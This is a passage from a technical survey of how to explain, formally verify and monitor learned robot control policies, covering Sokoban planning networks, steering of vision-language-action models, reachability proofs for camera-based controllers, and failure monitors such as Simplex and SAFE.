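Wulff and Cangelosi checked the approximation against real patching. The correlation between the two was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5. When the team reversed direction words such as "left", the approximation gave effects close to zero in several layers of π0.5 where real patching showed strong ones. Engineers therefore can't assume that the approximation works on a new model without checking it against some real patching, which takes more compute.

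### Sparse autoencoders and steering

Probes and patches test ideas that people already have. A sparse autoencoder is meant to suggest new ones. It starts from the observation that a single internal value often takes part in many unrelated concepts, and that a concept may be spread over many values. A second network therefore rewrites the values *a* as a much longer list of features *f*, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild *a* from the list:

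$$f = \max(0,\; W a + b), \qquad \hat{a} = V f + c$$

Training minimises

$$\lVert a - \hat{a}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises active features, with λ setting the strength of that penalty. People then look at the images that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name, such as "gripper closed". The name is a guess until someone tests it by changing the feature and observing the robot.

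This is harder for robots than for language models, because training an autoencoder takes a lot of data and the features it learns depend on that data. A good reconstruction can also be misleading. Wulff and Cangelosi cite a 2026 study of five VLAs by Bryce Grant and colleagues, which found that averaging the internal values over all input positions destroyed information the robot needed to act, even though the reconstruction scores were high.

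Once researchers have a direction *v* that seems to stand for a concept, they can steer the network by adding some amount α of it while the policy runs:

$$a' = a + \alpha v$$

The direction may come from a probe, an autoencoder or a comparison of successful and failed runs. Steering tests whether the concept affects behaviour, and if it does, engineers can use the same change to adjust the robot.

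### Plans inside a Sokoban network

The most complete explanations so far are of networks that play Sokoban. Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced their design, called DRC, in 2019. It has three layers that run three times before each move and keep a memory for every square of the board. Unlike the network of Groshev and colleagues, it learned by reinforcement learning rather than by copying a planner, and it was not given the rules of the game or a search program. It still played as if it were planning ahead, and it solved more levels when given extra time before its first move.

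Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plans. Their network's input was an 8 by 8 grid, with seven numbers encoding the contents of each square, rather than pixels. The levels had four boxes and four targets.

The team guessed that a plan would consist of facts about individual cells. For each cell, they asked which way the next box to leave it would move. The possible labels were the four directions and "never". In the nine-cell room, where the box has to go from 5 to 6 and then up to 3, the correct labels are "right" for cell 5, "up" for cell 6 and "never" for the rest. They asked a similar question about the direction from which the agent would next enter each cell. The correct labels are known only once the game is over, so a probe that predicts them early is detecting something like the network's plan.

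For each square, the probes used only the 32 memory values stored there, and they did far better than probes trained on the raw grid. When their predictions were drawn on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and some changed when the first path turned out to be blocked. The predictions also became more accurate while the agent was made to wait for five steps.

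To test whether the agent acted on these plans, the team built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally takes the short route. The team added the probe's direction for "never" to the network's memory at each square on the short route, and the probe's direction for the move into the long route at that route's start. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

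| Layer changed | Agent takes the long route | With random directions | Box takes the long route | With random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random directions varied widely between sets, but the probes' directions worked much better on average. This is strong evidence that the plan guides the agent, at least in handmade levels where a second route is available.

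In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tried something similar on hard levels with a DRC network that, unlike Bush's, receives an image. But the image is only 10 by 10 pixels, and each pixel is one square of the board (brown for a box, black for a wall), so it is hardly more difficult to read than Bush's grid, and neither network had to find a box in a photograph.

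Their probe for box directions predicted moves up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy. When they changed the network's memory to alter a box's direction, the agent followed the change 49.3% of the time on average. The rate rose to 82.5% when following a change to any one of the three other directions counted as a success, provided it didn't get the box stuck. Another probe predicted fairly well which box the agent would move next, with an F1 score of 74.2 out of 100, but changing the network along that probe's direction altered the agent's behaviour only 5.5% of the time. From the predictions alone, both probes would have appeared to have found part of the plan.

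A year later, part of the same team studied the same network without probes, examining its 96 channels one at a time (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). Each channel holds one memory value for each square of the board, and they found that 59 of the channels store planned movements. In the nine-cell room, a channel for pushing right would have a high value at cell 5, and one for pushing up would have a high value at cell 6. When the team erased what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37.

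The weights between the channels show how the network builds a plan:

1. The image starts short pieces of path next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Certain weights extend each piece by a square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. They prefer to continue straight and turn only when something is in the way.
3. A wall produces a negative value, which travels back along the path and erases it, so that another path can take over.
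4. Where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

The team tested the third step by making the values at some wall squares positive. The network then planned a route through the wall.

Because this account rests on the weights, it is meant to hold for every level, not only those the team watched. The team also found the main mechanisms in four other networks they had trained separately. Still, 21 of the channels have no label, and the interpretation has changed. In 2024 the team tentatively concluded that the network did not compare several plans before choosing one, but in 2025 they described paths that compete.

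An inspector with this kind of access could narrow down why the puzzle in the nine-cell room was ruined. If the channels showed the box going from cell 5 to 6 to 3, the plan was right and the network made its mistake in turning the plan into a move. If they showed the box going down from cell 5, the plan was wrong.

### Slowing down a robot arm

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, applied the same idea to much larger networks that work from real camera images. They studied the parts of a VLA called feedforward layers. The output of such a layer is a sum,

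$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

in which each unit *i* contributes a fixed list of numbers *w<sub>i</sub>*, multiplied by a strength *f<sub>i</sub>(x)* that depends on the input. Since *w<sub>i</sub>* has the same form as the network's final internal values, the team could run it through the output stage and see which words it favours. One unit in π0-FAST, a version of π0 that writes its actions as tokens, favours "slow", "slowest", "calm" and "calmer". This gives people a way to name units without training an autoencoder.

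π0-FAST only ever outputs movements, so its training on robots might have wiped out these meanings. The team inspected ten units from each layer before and after that training and found recognisable themes at similar rates. Units that favour action tokens appeared in every layer, most of all in the last.

To steer the robot, the team chose a set of units with a common theme and fixed their strength at a value α, whatever the input:

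$$f_i(x) \rightarrow \alpha \quad \text{for every unit } i \text{ in the set}$$

They first tried this on OpenVLA in simulation, with ten runs of each of ten LIBERO-Long tasks. Activating 10 or 20 "fast" units moved the gripper 27.73% further on average than activating "slow" ones, and up to 148.54% further in some settings. "Up" units from the second half of the network had much more effect than those from the first half.

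The team had to train π0-FAST further for the real robot, a UR5 arm. They recorded 75 demonstrations of putting a toy penguin into a basket at three heights, and 120 of placing a toy seal on a plate at three speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed, so the model had no direct way to connect the word "low" with a low path. Then they set six units at a time and ran each version ten times.

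| Units set | Compared with the unsteered model |
|---|---|
| "Low" | Lowest paths of all versions |
| "High" | About the same |
| "Slow" and "safe" | Smallest movements per step of all versions |
| "Fast" and "risk" | About the same |
| Six random units | Little difference |

Adding the words to the instruction, as in "low place penguin in basket", had a weaker effect than setting the units. The comparison with random units makes it unlikely that just any disturbance of the network would have lowered the arm.

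In the speed test, the team calculated every version's commands at each step but carried out only those of the unsteered model, so that all versions could be compared on the same images. Steering therefore never slowed the arm itself. In the height test, the steered model did control the arm.

Only half of the interventions on the arm worked. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already treat its normal movement as high and fast. The units' names are also quite imprecise. One of the "low" units is linked to "high" almost as strongly, and the team warns that a set of "slow" units might represent both being careful and being stuck. A unit's meaning can also shift between models and tasks, so an operator who pressed a "careful" button built this way couldn't be sure of getting the same behaviour after an update.

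### What defenders would count as success

An explanation can be interesting without being useful to people who work with the robot. Defenders of this view generally hope explanations will have at least one practical use: helping engineers predict failures, helping them repair one behaviour without breaking others, or giving operators true answers to their questions.

The Pong map could have led to the prediction that the agent, if it had learned a fixed routine, would lose to an opponent that moves unpredictably. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent wasn't robust, but *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) lists this among the claims about saliency maps that nobody had backed with an experiment. For a wheel loader, a useful prediction would cover a situation missing from the performance record, such as a wet bucket in low sun, and engineers would then test it.

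There is better evidence for repairs. The Sokoban network, trained on 10 by 10 boards, failed on a larger level with a long zigzag path. Taufeeque and colleagues knew which weights extend a path. When they multiplied those weights by 1.2, the network solved that level and similar ones up to 25 by 25. With a factor of 1.4, it solved a 40 by 40 level. Neither change required new data or retraining. However, the team had to replace the network's final stage with a small probe to run it on big boards, so the policy they tested was not quite the original.

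Saliency maps have also helped researchers find faults in training. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps of Greydanus and colleagues showed that weak agents followed the corridors and ignored the ghosts. When the team checked the scoring, they found that the agent lost no points when a ghost caught it, which a designer can fix. In VLAs, Wulff and Cangelosi point to COAST, a 2026 steering method that uses differences between successful and failed runs to bring out skills a policy has but doesn't normally use. A repaired network, like a retrained one, needs new trials.

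The Sokoban DRC network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, and an operator would reasonably ask whether it is stuck. The policy of Groshev and colleagues really was stuck when it stepped back and forth between two boxes. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that the DRC network's plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times. When they gave standing still a smaller penalty than walking, the agent spent more of that time standing still. The network is using the time to finish its plan, so the operator should leave it alone. Someone would still have to put this explanation on a screen, in words an operator can use within seconds.

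The main doubt is whether such explanations will scale to larger networks. The DRC network has 1.29 million weights, and π0.7 has nearly 4,000 times as many. The right concepts were also easy to guess in Sokoban, because the game consists of squares and four directions. Nobody has a list of the right concepts for shovelling gravel, and autoencoders have not yet produced one that engineers can rely on. So far, explanations of VLAs cover isolated properties such as height and speed, and none traces a whole task from image to movement.

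Patching can show why a loader turned left on one occasion, and steering can make it drive lower or slower. A certifier would still want more, because neither method rules out a dangerous movement in an untested scene.

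## The view that safety should be proved

Engineers can try to prove that a policy never makes a dangerous movement, even in scenes that nobody has tested. The proof covers every case that fits its written assumptions, such as how hard the machine can brake and which images its camera can deliver. Trials can only show that a policy is unlikely to fail more often than a certain rate, whereas a proof rules out failure as long as its assumptions hold.

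Proving that a network is safe doesn't require understanding how it works, which can be difficult. Taufeeque and colleagues needed two papers to work out which parts of a Sokoban network store its planned movements. A verifier, the program that searches for a proof, calculates how large or small each value in the network can become, whatever that value represents.

### Bounds for a two-pixel controller

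Take a controller that turns the brightness of two pixels into a speed *u*, in metres per second:

$$u = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$$

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, replaces a negative number with zero and leaves any other number alone. Suppose *x*<sub>1</sub> lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and *x*<sub>2</sub> between 0.1 and 0.3. A tester could never try every such image, because there are infinitely many. A verifier needs only the two extremes. The speed is lowest when the first pixel is at its darkest and the second at its brightest, and highest the other way round:

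$$2(0.4) - 0.3 = 0.5 \qquad\qquad 2(0.6) - 0.1 = 1.1$$

If the speed limit is 1.2 metres per second, this proves that the controller obeys it for every image in the range.

In a larger network, the verifier finds a range for each value in the first layer, uses those to find ranges for the second, and continues to the output. This method, called bound propagation, can give ranges that are too wide. Suppose we add a second unit, ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>), which ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, and the output is the first unit minus the second. Subtracting the ranges gives an output between 0 and 1. But both units are always positive here, so the output is (2*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>) − (*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>), which equals *x*<sub>1</sub> and lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The wider range comes from pairing the first unit's lowest value with the second unit's highest, although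 no image produces both.

Better verifiers therefore keep a formula in terms of the pixels for each value as well as a range. This gets harder when the input *z* of a ReLU can be negative or positive, because the unit's response then has a bend in it. If *z* lies between *l* (below zero) and *h* (above zero), the verifier encloses the bend between straight lines:

$$0 \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{h\,(z-l)}{h-l}$$

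With *l* = −1 and *h* = 1, the upper line allows an output of 0.5 at *z* = 0, where the true output is 0. The verifier can remove this slack by treating negative and positive *z* as separate cases, but *n* such units can produce 2<sup>n</sup> cases. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) lists two other families of methods: one treats the question as an optimisation problem, and the other combines bounds with a search for a counterexample.

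### From one output to a reachable set

Now let the controller drive a cart towards a wall. The brightness of the first pixel is half the cart's distance *d* from the wall in metres, and the second pixel depends only on the lighting. The cart starts between 0.8 and 1.2 metres away, so both pixels have the same ranges as before. Every half second, the distance changes to

$$d' = d - 0.5\,u$$

The cart's reachable set is all the states it could enter from these starts. If no state in the set has a distance to the wall of zero or less, the cart can't hit the wall.

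| Distance from the wall, in metres | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reachable set | 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.45 to 0.75 | 0.28 to 0.53 |
| Calculated from separate ranges | 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.25 to 0.95 | −0.18 to 0.95 |

The second row combines the range of distances with the range of speeds, so it allows for a cart that starts closest to the wall and drives fastest. But a closer cart drives more slowly, because *u* = *d* − *x*<sub>2</sub>. Substituting this gives *d*′ = 0.5*d* + 0.5*x*<sub>2</sub>, and the true set shrinks while the calculated one grows. Each step also starts from the previous step's overestimate. After two steps the verifier can't exclude a collision, although this cart never gets within 10 centimetres of the wall.

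Such errors only enlarge the calculated set, so it always contains the true one. If the calculated set stays clear of the wall, the cart does too. Otherwise, the result is "undecided" and the engineers have learned little.

### Positions and pixels

The proof for the cart used an exact formula for the camera, but engineers have no such formula for a real camera. A rule such as "stay on the runway" is about positions, so the verifier has to know which images could occur at each position. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* that someone would have to define every image that looks like a runway.

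Much work on verifying networks starts from one image and lets each pixel change by a small amount. But Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) note in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that a slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel. Limits large enough to cover such changes would also allow so many other images that the verifier could prove nothing useful.

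### A network that draws the runway

Katz and colleagues trained a second network to stand in for the camera. Their test case, which several later teams have reused, is a Cessna that rolls along a runway at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. A small network estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the centreline (*p*, in metres) and how far its nose points away from the runway's direction (*θ*, in degrees). A fixed rule sets the steering angle:

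$$\phi = -0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta$$

An aircraft that is 5 metres to one side and points 10 degrees outwards steers back by 8.1 degrees. The images came from a flight simulator and were shrunk to 8 by 16 grey pixels.

The stand-in for the camera is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network learns to draw images that a second can't tell from real ones. The drawing network receives *p*, *θ* and two extra numbers for everything else that varies, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. It learned from 10,000 images of a 200-metre stretch of runway. The team then trained a simpler network to copy it, with four hidden layers of 256 units, because most verifiers couldn't handle the original. The proof goes as follows:

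1. Join the drawing network to the controller. The combined network takes in four numbers, and the pixels become internal values like any others.
2. Divide all positions within 11 metres of the centreline and 30 degrees of the right direction into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree.
3. For each cell, find the lowest and highest steering angle over all positions in the cell and all allowed values of the two extra numbers.
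4. Use the equations of motion to list the cells the aircraft could be in next.
5. Mark the cells off the runway as unsafe, then mark every cell that could lead to a marked one, and repeat until nothing changes. Any cell still unmarked is safe.

The team proved that an aircraft that starts on the runway with a fairly small heading error stays on it. They could not determine whether this holds when the aircraft starts near the edge with its nose pointing outwards, and in many of these cases it probably has no room to turn. They also proved that an aircraft starting within 10 metres of the centreline and 10 degrees of the right direction reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

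Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, tightened these sets by treating drawing, steering and motion as one calculation, as the substitution did in the cart example. They then did the same for two control steps at once. The table compares the number of cells the aircraft could be in.

| Method | Two steps after starting in one cell | Once the set stops changing | Computing time |
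|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues, as rerun by Cai and colleagues | 55 | 661 | Not given |
| One step at a time | 40 | 383 | 51 hours |
| Two steps at once | 25 | 240 | 3,955 hours |

The smallest set took over five months of machine time, spread over several computers. Whether a proof succeeds can depend on the extra precision. When the team doubled the height and width of the cells, only the two-step method could still prove that the aircraft stays on the runway.

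### Braking for a stopped car

Using cells makes the calculated set of reachable states larger than the true one. Cai and colleagues also studied a car braking for a stopped vehicle, with distance and speed divided into 100 × 100 cells. In the slowest cells the car moves at most 1.5 centimetres per control step, but that is enough for the calculated set to touch the next cell, which is 60 centimetres long. That whole cell then counts as reachable, then the one after it, until the set includes a collision. The team couldn't prove any cell safe when they calculated one step at a time, but calculating three steps at once let them prove 2,669 cells safe, with 3,868 left undecided.

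*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) later redesigned the image model by removing the GAN's extra numbers, so the network draws exactly one image for each position. The method finds the pixels that matter to the controller much as Greydanus and colleagues did, but covers patches of the image instead of blurring them. Training gives those pixels more weight and penalises any drawn image that leads the controller to a different action than the real image would. On four control tasks, with images of 96 by 96 pixels and 20 steps per run, the range for the measure of how safely a run ends was 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. The vision part still caused 67–78% of the remaining looseness on average.

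However, a model with one image per position can't represent a change in the weather. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) restored the extra numbers but tied each one to a physical quantity, such as the lighting. An engineer can then state which conditions a proof covers, which isn't possible with a GAN's unlabelled numbers. Their colour image model has 29,000 weights, compared with 3.86 million for the earlier GAN. It also matches the structure of simulator frames better, with a similarity score of 0.823 against 0.489, where 1 is a perfect match.

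They also improved the search for proofs. Their program first simulates many runs from each cell to look for a crash, then calculates reachable sets forwards and splits cells that remain undecided. It can also start from a crash and work backwards to the states that could lead to it. This backward search settled more cells than any other step.

| Cells in the braking problem | Cai and colleagues, grey images | Akinwande and colleagues, same image model | Akinwande and colleagues, own colour model |
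|---|---|---|---|
| Proved safe | 2,669 | 6,536 | 4,677 |
| Contain a start that leads to a crash | 3,463 | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Undecided | 3,868 | 0 | 1,825 |
| GPU-hours | 374 | 1,043 | 550 |

The finished proof in the middle column also shows how well the simulations did. Cai and colleagues ran 5,000 from each of the 10,000 cells, and these missed a crash in only one cell. The proof took a thousand GPU-hours and established that the simulations had missed no other cell, which no number of simulations could have shown. Someone who thinks measured performance is enough could reasonably doubt that this justified the computation, but random simulation finds crashes unusually easily when only two quantities vary.

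### Images from geometry

Estornell and colleagues divide a scene into objects and describe how each one rotates or shifts in the image as the state changes, rather than using a learned image model. For a robot with two linked arms, the first arm's picture rotates with its joint, and the second arm's picture rotates with its own joint and moves with the end of the first arm. If the first joint is between 45 and 50 degrees, the verifier can calculate an upper and a lower limit for every pixel, combine the objects into one image, and carry the limits through the controller.

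Because these limits follow from geometry, the reachable set must contain every state that the described scene allows. A set computed with a GAN may miss states that a real image would have led to. But the geometric method requires someone to specify each object's outline and how it moves, so it suits a runway's painted lines better than its skid marks and would not work for a crumpled shirt.

### A contract for the vision step

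Engineers can also keep images out of the proof entirely. A perception contract, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it, gives for each true state *x* a set *M*(*x*) of estimates that the vision step may return. It has to meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every environment the contract covers, the vision step's estimate lies in *M*(*x*).
- **Correctness:** the machine stays safe whichever estimates in *M*(*x*) its controller receives.

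A contract for the taxiing aircraft might allow errors of up to 1 metre in *p* and 2 degrees in *θ*. The steering angle is then wrong by at most 0.74 × 1 + 0.44 × 2 = 1.62 degrees. Engineers can use ordinary reachable sets to check whether the aircraft stays on the runway with any error up to that size.

Correctness can be proved in this way, but conformance usually has to be tested. If a share *p̂* of *n* sampled images fits the contract, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the true share *s* satisfies

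$$s \;\ge\; \hat{p} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

If 9,990 of 10,000 sampled images fit the contract, then with 95% confidence at least 98.7% of all such images do. The taxiing aircraft adjusts its steering once a second, so it uses 16 images in 16 seconds. Even if those images resemble the sample, the chance that at least one breaks the contract could be as high as 21%, and the proof of correctness doesn't cover a run in which that happens.

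Li and colleagues applied contracts to an aircraft that lands by camera and a drone that flies through gates. Their program searches for weather and lighting conditions under which it can prove safety, and it can also find conditions that threaten safety, such as a low sun. The team describes the vision step as far too complex for network verifiers, but the program needs only that step's inputs and outputs, so the size of the network matters much less.

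A contract can also be used to correct mistakes while the machine is running. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) trained a network to work backwards from an estimate to the true states that could have produced it. Their simulated car then acts on the riskiest of these states, such as the shortest plausible distance to the car ahead. This kept the car safe in 33 of 45 scenarios that had ended in a safety violation without it, and made the corrected runs only 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the other 12 failures to contracts that didn't fully fit the vision step.

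This approach assumes a separate vision step whose estimates engineers can compare with the truth. An end-to-end policy outputs only movements. Engineers could write a contract for the movements instead, but they would need to know which movements are acceptable in each state. That is feasible for steering but much harder for clearing a table.

### Guarantees with a probability attached

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, mix proof with sampling. They draw starting states at random and try to prove for each one that the vehicle stays in its lane for a set number of steps, whatever image the GAN draws. If they succeed for *V* of *N* starts, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*

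$$P(\text{safe start}) \;\ge\; \frac{V}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

The team used 2,000 starts. If all of them passed, this formula would guarantee with 95% confidence that at least 97% of starts are safe. The exact calculation for trials without a failure would raise the guaranteed share to 99.85%. Each check covers every series of images the GAN could generate, whereas an ordinary trial tests only one. Ma and colleagues also trained their controllers to be easier to verify, which raised the guaranteed share in simulated taxiing, simulated driving and on a small physical car. The images were again only 8 by 16 grey pixels.

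A guarantee of this kind can fail when the surroundings change. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) therefore calculate two probabilities. They first use recorded runs to estimate a range for how often the vision step makes each kind of error, and calculate the highest chance of failure within those ranges. Then they collect data in the new surroundings and calculate the probability that the error frequencies there fall within the same ranges. A certifier might learn, for example, that there is a 95% chance that the ranges hold at the new site, and that if they do, at least 99% of runs are safe. At a site with worse light, the first number would drop, and the certifier would know not to rely on the second. Engineers use conformal prediction, another statistical method, mainly to set alarms while a policy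 runs.

### Proofs for policies that plan with facts

Policies that choose actions from a symbolic state can be verified without a camera model. In 2022 Marcel Vinzent, Marcel Steinmetz and Jörg Hoffmann, from the Saarland group that also searches for avoidable failures, published a way to do this by predicate abstraction. The method groups all states that agree on a few chosen predicates, or true-or-false facts, which can reduce an enormous number of states to a handful of groups.

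In the nine-cell Sokoban room with the goal in cell 3, a suitable predicate is "the box is against the left or bottom wall", because the puzzle is then lost. This predicate divides all positions into lost ones and open ones. The verifier checks whether there is any open position from which the network would move to a lost one. It can do this without listing the positions, by combining the rules of the game with bounds on the network.

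Suppose the verifier finds a bad move, where the network chooses "down" with the agent in cell 2 and the box in cell 5. This matters only if the agent can reach that position. The verifier adds a second predicate, "the agent is directly above the box", which splits the open group in two. If all the bad moves are in the half where the agent is above the box, and no position in the other half leads into it, an agent that starts in the other half never loses the puzzle. If the result is still inconclusive, the verifier adds another predicate. The cells in the taxiing proof also group states, but on a fixed grid.

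The method requires a network whose inputs are the variables that the predicates describe. With an image-based network, the verifier would have to check whether any image with the box in cell 5 makes the network choose "down", but "the box is in cell 5" is not a formula over pixels. This is easy to fix for a drawn game, because the drawing program determines the image exactly from the facts. Engineers still need a camera model for photographs of a real box.

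### Camera models and the size of a VLA

The main objection to all these proofs is that they are only as good as their model of the camera. The taxiing proof does not cover dusk, rain or another runway, because the 10,000 images used to train the GAN included none of these. Katz and colleagues also had to narrow the range of the GAN's extra numbers after finding odd-looking images at its edges. In the braking problem, every cell is settled only for the older grey GAN, which is the least realistic image model. Akinwande and colleagues found that it gets the average brightness about right but loses the structure of the scene.

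Defenders reply that the proof at least makes this assumption explicit, so others can test it. Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image was from the nearest image their network could generate, and used the distances to reject a version that left out parts of the centreline. Ma and colleagues go further and prove that the guarantee carries over to the real camera if every real image lies within a known distance of a generated one. This is a good reply for a runway, where the view varies little and engineers can photograph it in all weathers. But nobody can check every real image, so this condition still has to be supported by measurement rather than proof.

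Size is the harder problem. The largest vision network that Akinwande and colleagues tested has 1.73 million weights and uses attention, as VLAs do. In about ten GPU-hours they could verify 10 cells with it, compared with 120 with a simpler network of 98,000 weights. But the larger network estimated distances more than twice as accurately, so a developer who chose the one that is easier to verify would get a system that drives worse. π0.7 has roughly 3,000 times as many weights as the larger network, and each of its images has almost 200 times as many pixels as the braking network's 32-by-32 images. A proof about π0.7 would also have to cover the random noise from which its movements start.

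As variables are added, the number of cells grows even faster than the network. Dividing distance and speed into 100 parts each gives 10,000 cells. An arm with seven joints, each with an angle and a speed, would have 10<sup>28</sup> cells if divided the same way. Geng and colleagues split cells only where it helps, but still left about 1% of a two-variable problem undecided after 400 seconds and 56% of a four-variable braking problem undecided after 800 seconds.

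Verification has improved quickly, from tiny grey runway images in 2021 to most of a braking problem with colour images in 2026, but nothing in this work suggests that anyone will soon prove a whole VLA safe. A more realistic plan is to leave the large policy unverified and prove the safety of a simple backup, such as a controller that brings a wheel loader to a halt. The backup only helps if something switches it on while the loader still has room to stop.

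## The view that the policy should be watched and a person able to take over

Some engineers accept a robot policy that nobody can explain or verify, as long as something detects its failures early enough for a backup controller or a person to take over. A driving instructor supervises a learner in much the same way, using a second brake pedal when needed without being able to see how the learner decides when to brake.

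If a policy fails in 10 of every 100 runs and a monitor catches eight of those failures in time, only two do harm. To get the same result without a monitor, developers would have to raise the policy's success rate from 90% to 98%. Supporters also argue that a person can hardly be responsible for a machine they can't stop. But the alarms have to come early, and they can't interrupt so many good runs that the robot gets little done.

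### Two early designs

Dean Pomerleau faced this problem with ALVINN, the van-steering network. On an unfamiliar road it still produced a steering direction, with no sign that the direction was unreliable. In 1992 Pomerleau, in *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, added a second set of outputs that redrew the 30 by 32 pixel image from the network's few internal values. Those values had room only for features that were common in training, such as road edges, so the network redrew familiar roads well and unfamiliar ones badly. The correlation between the image *I* and the redrawing *R* measures how well they match:

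$$\rho(I,R) = \frac{\overline{IR} - \bar{I}\,\bar{R}}{\sigma_I\,\sigma_R}$$

The bars are averages over all pixels, and σ is the spread of brightness. On a road that began as a single lane and became a two-lane street, the redrawing error, 1 − ρ, rose and fell with the steering error, with a correlation of 0.92. The van drove faster when the redrawing was good. Pomerleau also ran several networks at once, each for a different kind of road, and steered with whichever one redrew the road best. But Pomerleau attributes the method's success to the network's small size and narrow training. A VLA is large and broadly trained, so the same test may not work on it.

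Simplex, a design that Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, combines a complex controller that does the job well, a simple one that engineers trust, and a switch that tracks the state of the machine. The complex controller stays in charge only while the simple one could still keep the machine safe. This doesn't involve judging how reliable the complex controller is. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which has its own flight-control software and can fall back on control laws from the older 747.

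For a wheel loader approaching a wall, the simple controller could just brake. Let *d* be the distance to the wall, *v* the loader's top speed, Δ the time until the next check and *b* the braking rate. The policy may stay in control as long as

$$d > v\,\Delta + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

With a top speed of 4 metres per second, a check every half second and braking of 2 metres per second squared, the right-hand side is 2 + 4 = 6 metres. If the loader is any closer, the switch applies the brakes. This works whatever the policy was about to do, so nobody has to analyse the network. It requires a reliable distance measurement and a backup action that is safe in itself, as stopping usually is for a loader but not for an aircraft.

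### How SAFE turns internal values into an alarm

Many failures never bring a machine near a physical limit. For example, a robot that closes its gripper beside a cup and carries on as if it were holding the cup breaks no rule about distance or speed. Recent monitors therefore learn to recognise failure from examples.

Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, plotted the internal values of π0-FAST during simulated tasks and found that failing runs from different tasks ended up in the same region. A run in which the robot dropped a pot moved into that region when things went wrong. This suggested that one monitor might work for many tasks, including new ones. They built it as follows:

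1. Run the VLA on several tasks and label each run as a success or a failure. Nobody has to mark the moment when a run went wrong.
2. Each time the VLA plans its next actions, record the values in its last layer and combine them into one list, *e<sub>t</sub>*.
3. Pass this list through a very small network *g*, convert the result to a number between 0 and 1 with a function σ, and add it to the total so far:

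$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big)$$

4. Train *g* so that this failure score stays low in successful runs and rises quickly in failed ones. With *y* = 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, training minimises the following sum over all runs:

$$\sum_i \Big[\, y_i \sum_t (t - s_t) + (1-y_i)\sum_t s_t \Big]$$

5. While the robot works, compare the score with a threshold that changes over time, δ<sub>t</sub>. If the score is higher, stop the robot or call a person.

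If *g* produces 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 in four successive steps, the score rises from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.4 and 1.3. If the threshold at the fourth step were 0.8, the score would exceed it and trigger the alarm. A second version of SAFE uses a network with a memory instead of a running total.

The team tested SAFE with OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST on the ten long simulated tasks of LIBERO-10, and with a copy of π0 in a second simulator. They paired failed runs with successful ones and measured ROC-AUC, the percentage of pairs in which the failed run gets the higher score. Guessing would give 50. On tasks not used to train the monitor, SAFE averaged 78.0 and the best earlier method 73.9, so SAFE still misranked more than one pair in five.

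On a real arm, the team recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks and kept three tasks out of training. SAFE again did best, and it takes less than a millisecond per step. In two failures that Gu and colleagues illustrate, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper. An alarm that late can only prevent further damage.

### Setting the threshold

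SAFE sets its threshold using conformal prediction, which needs only a collection of past successes. Suppose engineers have 99 successful runs and want false alarms in at most 5% of successful runs. They take the highest failure score from each run, sort the 99 scores, and use the 95th smallest as the threshold.

If a new successful run resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all 100 scores. It exceeds the threshold only in places 96 to 100, which has a probability of 5%. The engineers don't need to know anything else about how the scores vary. With *n* past successes and a false-alarm target of α, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest score, where

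$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

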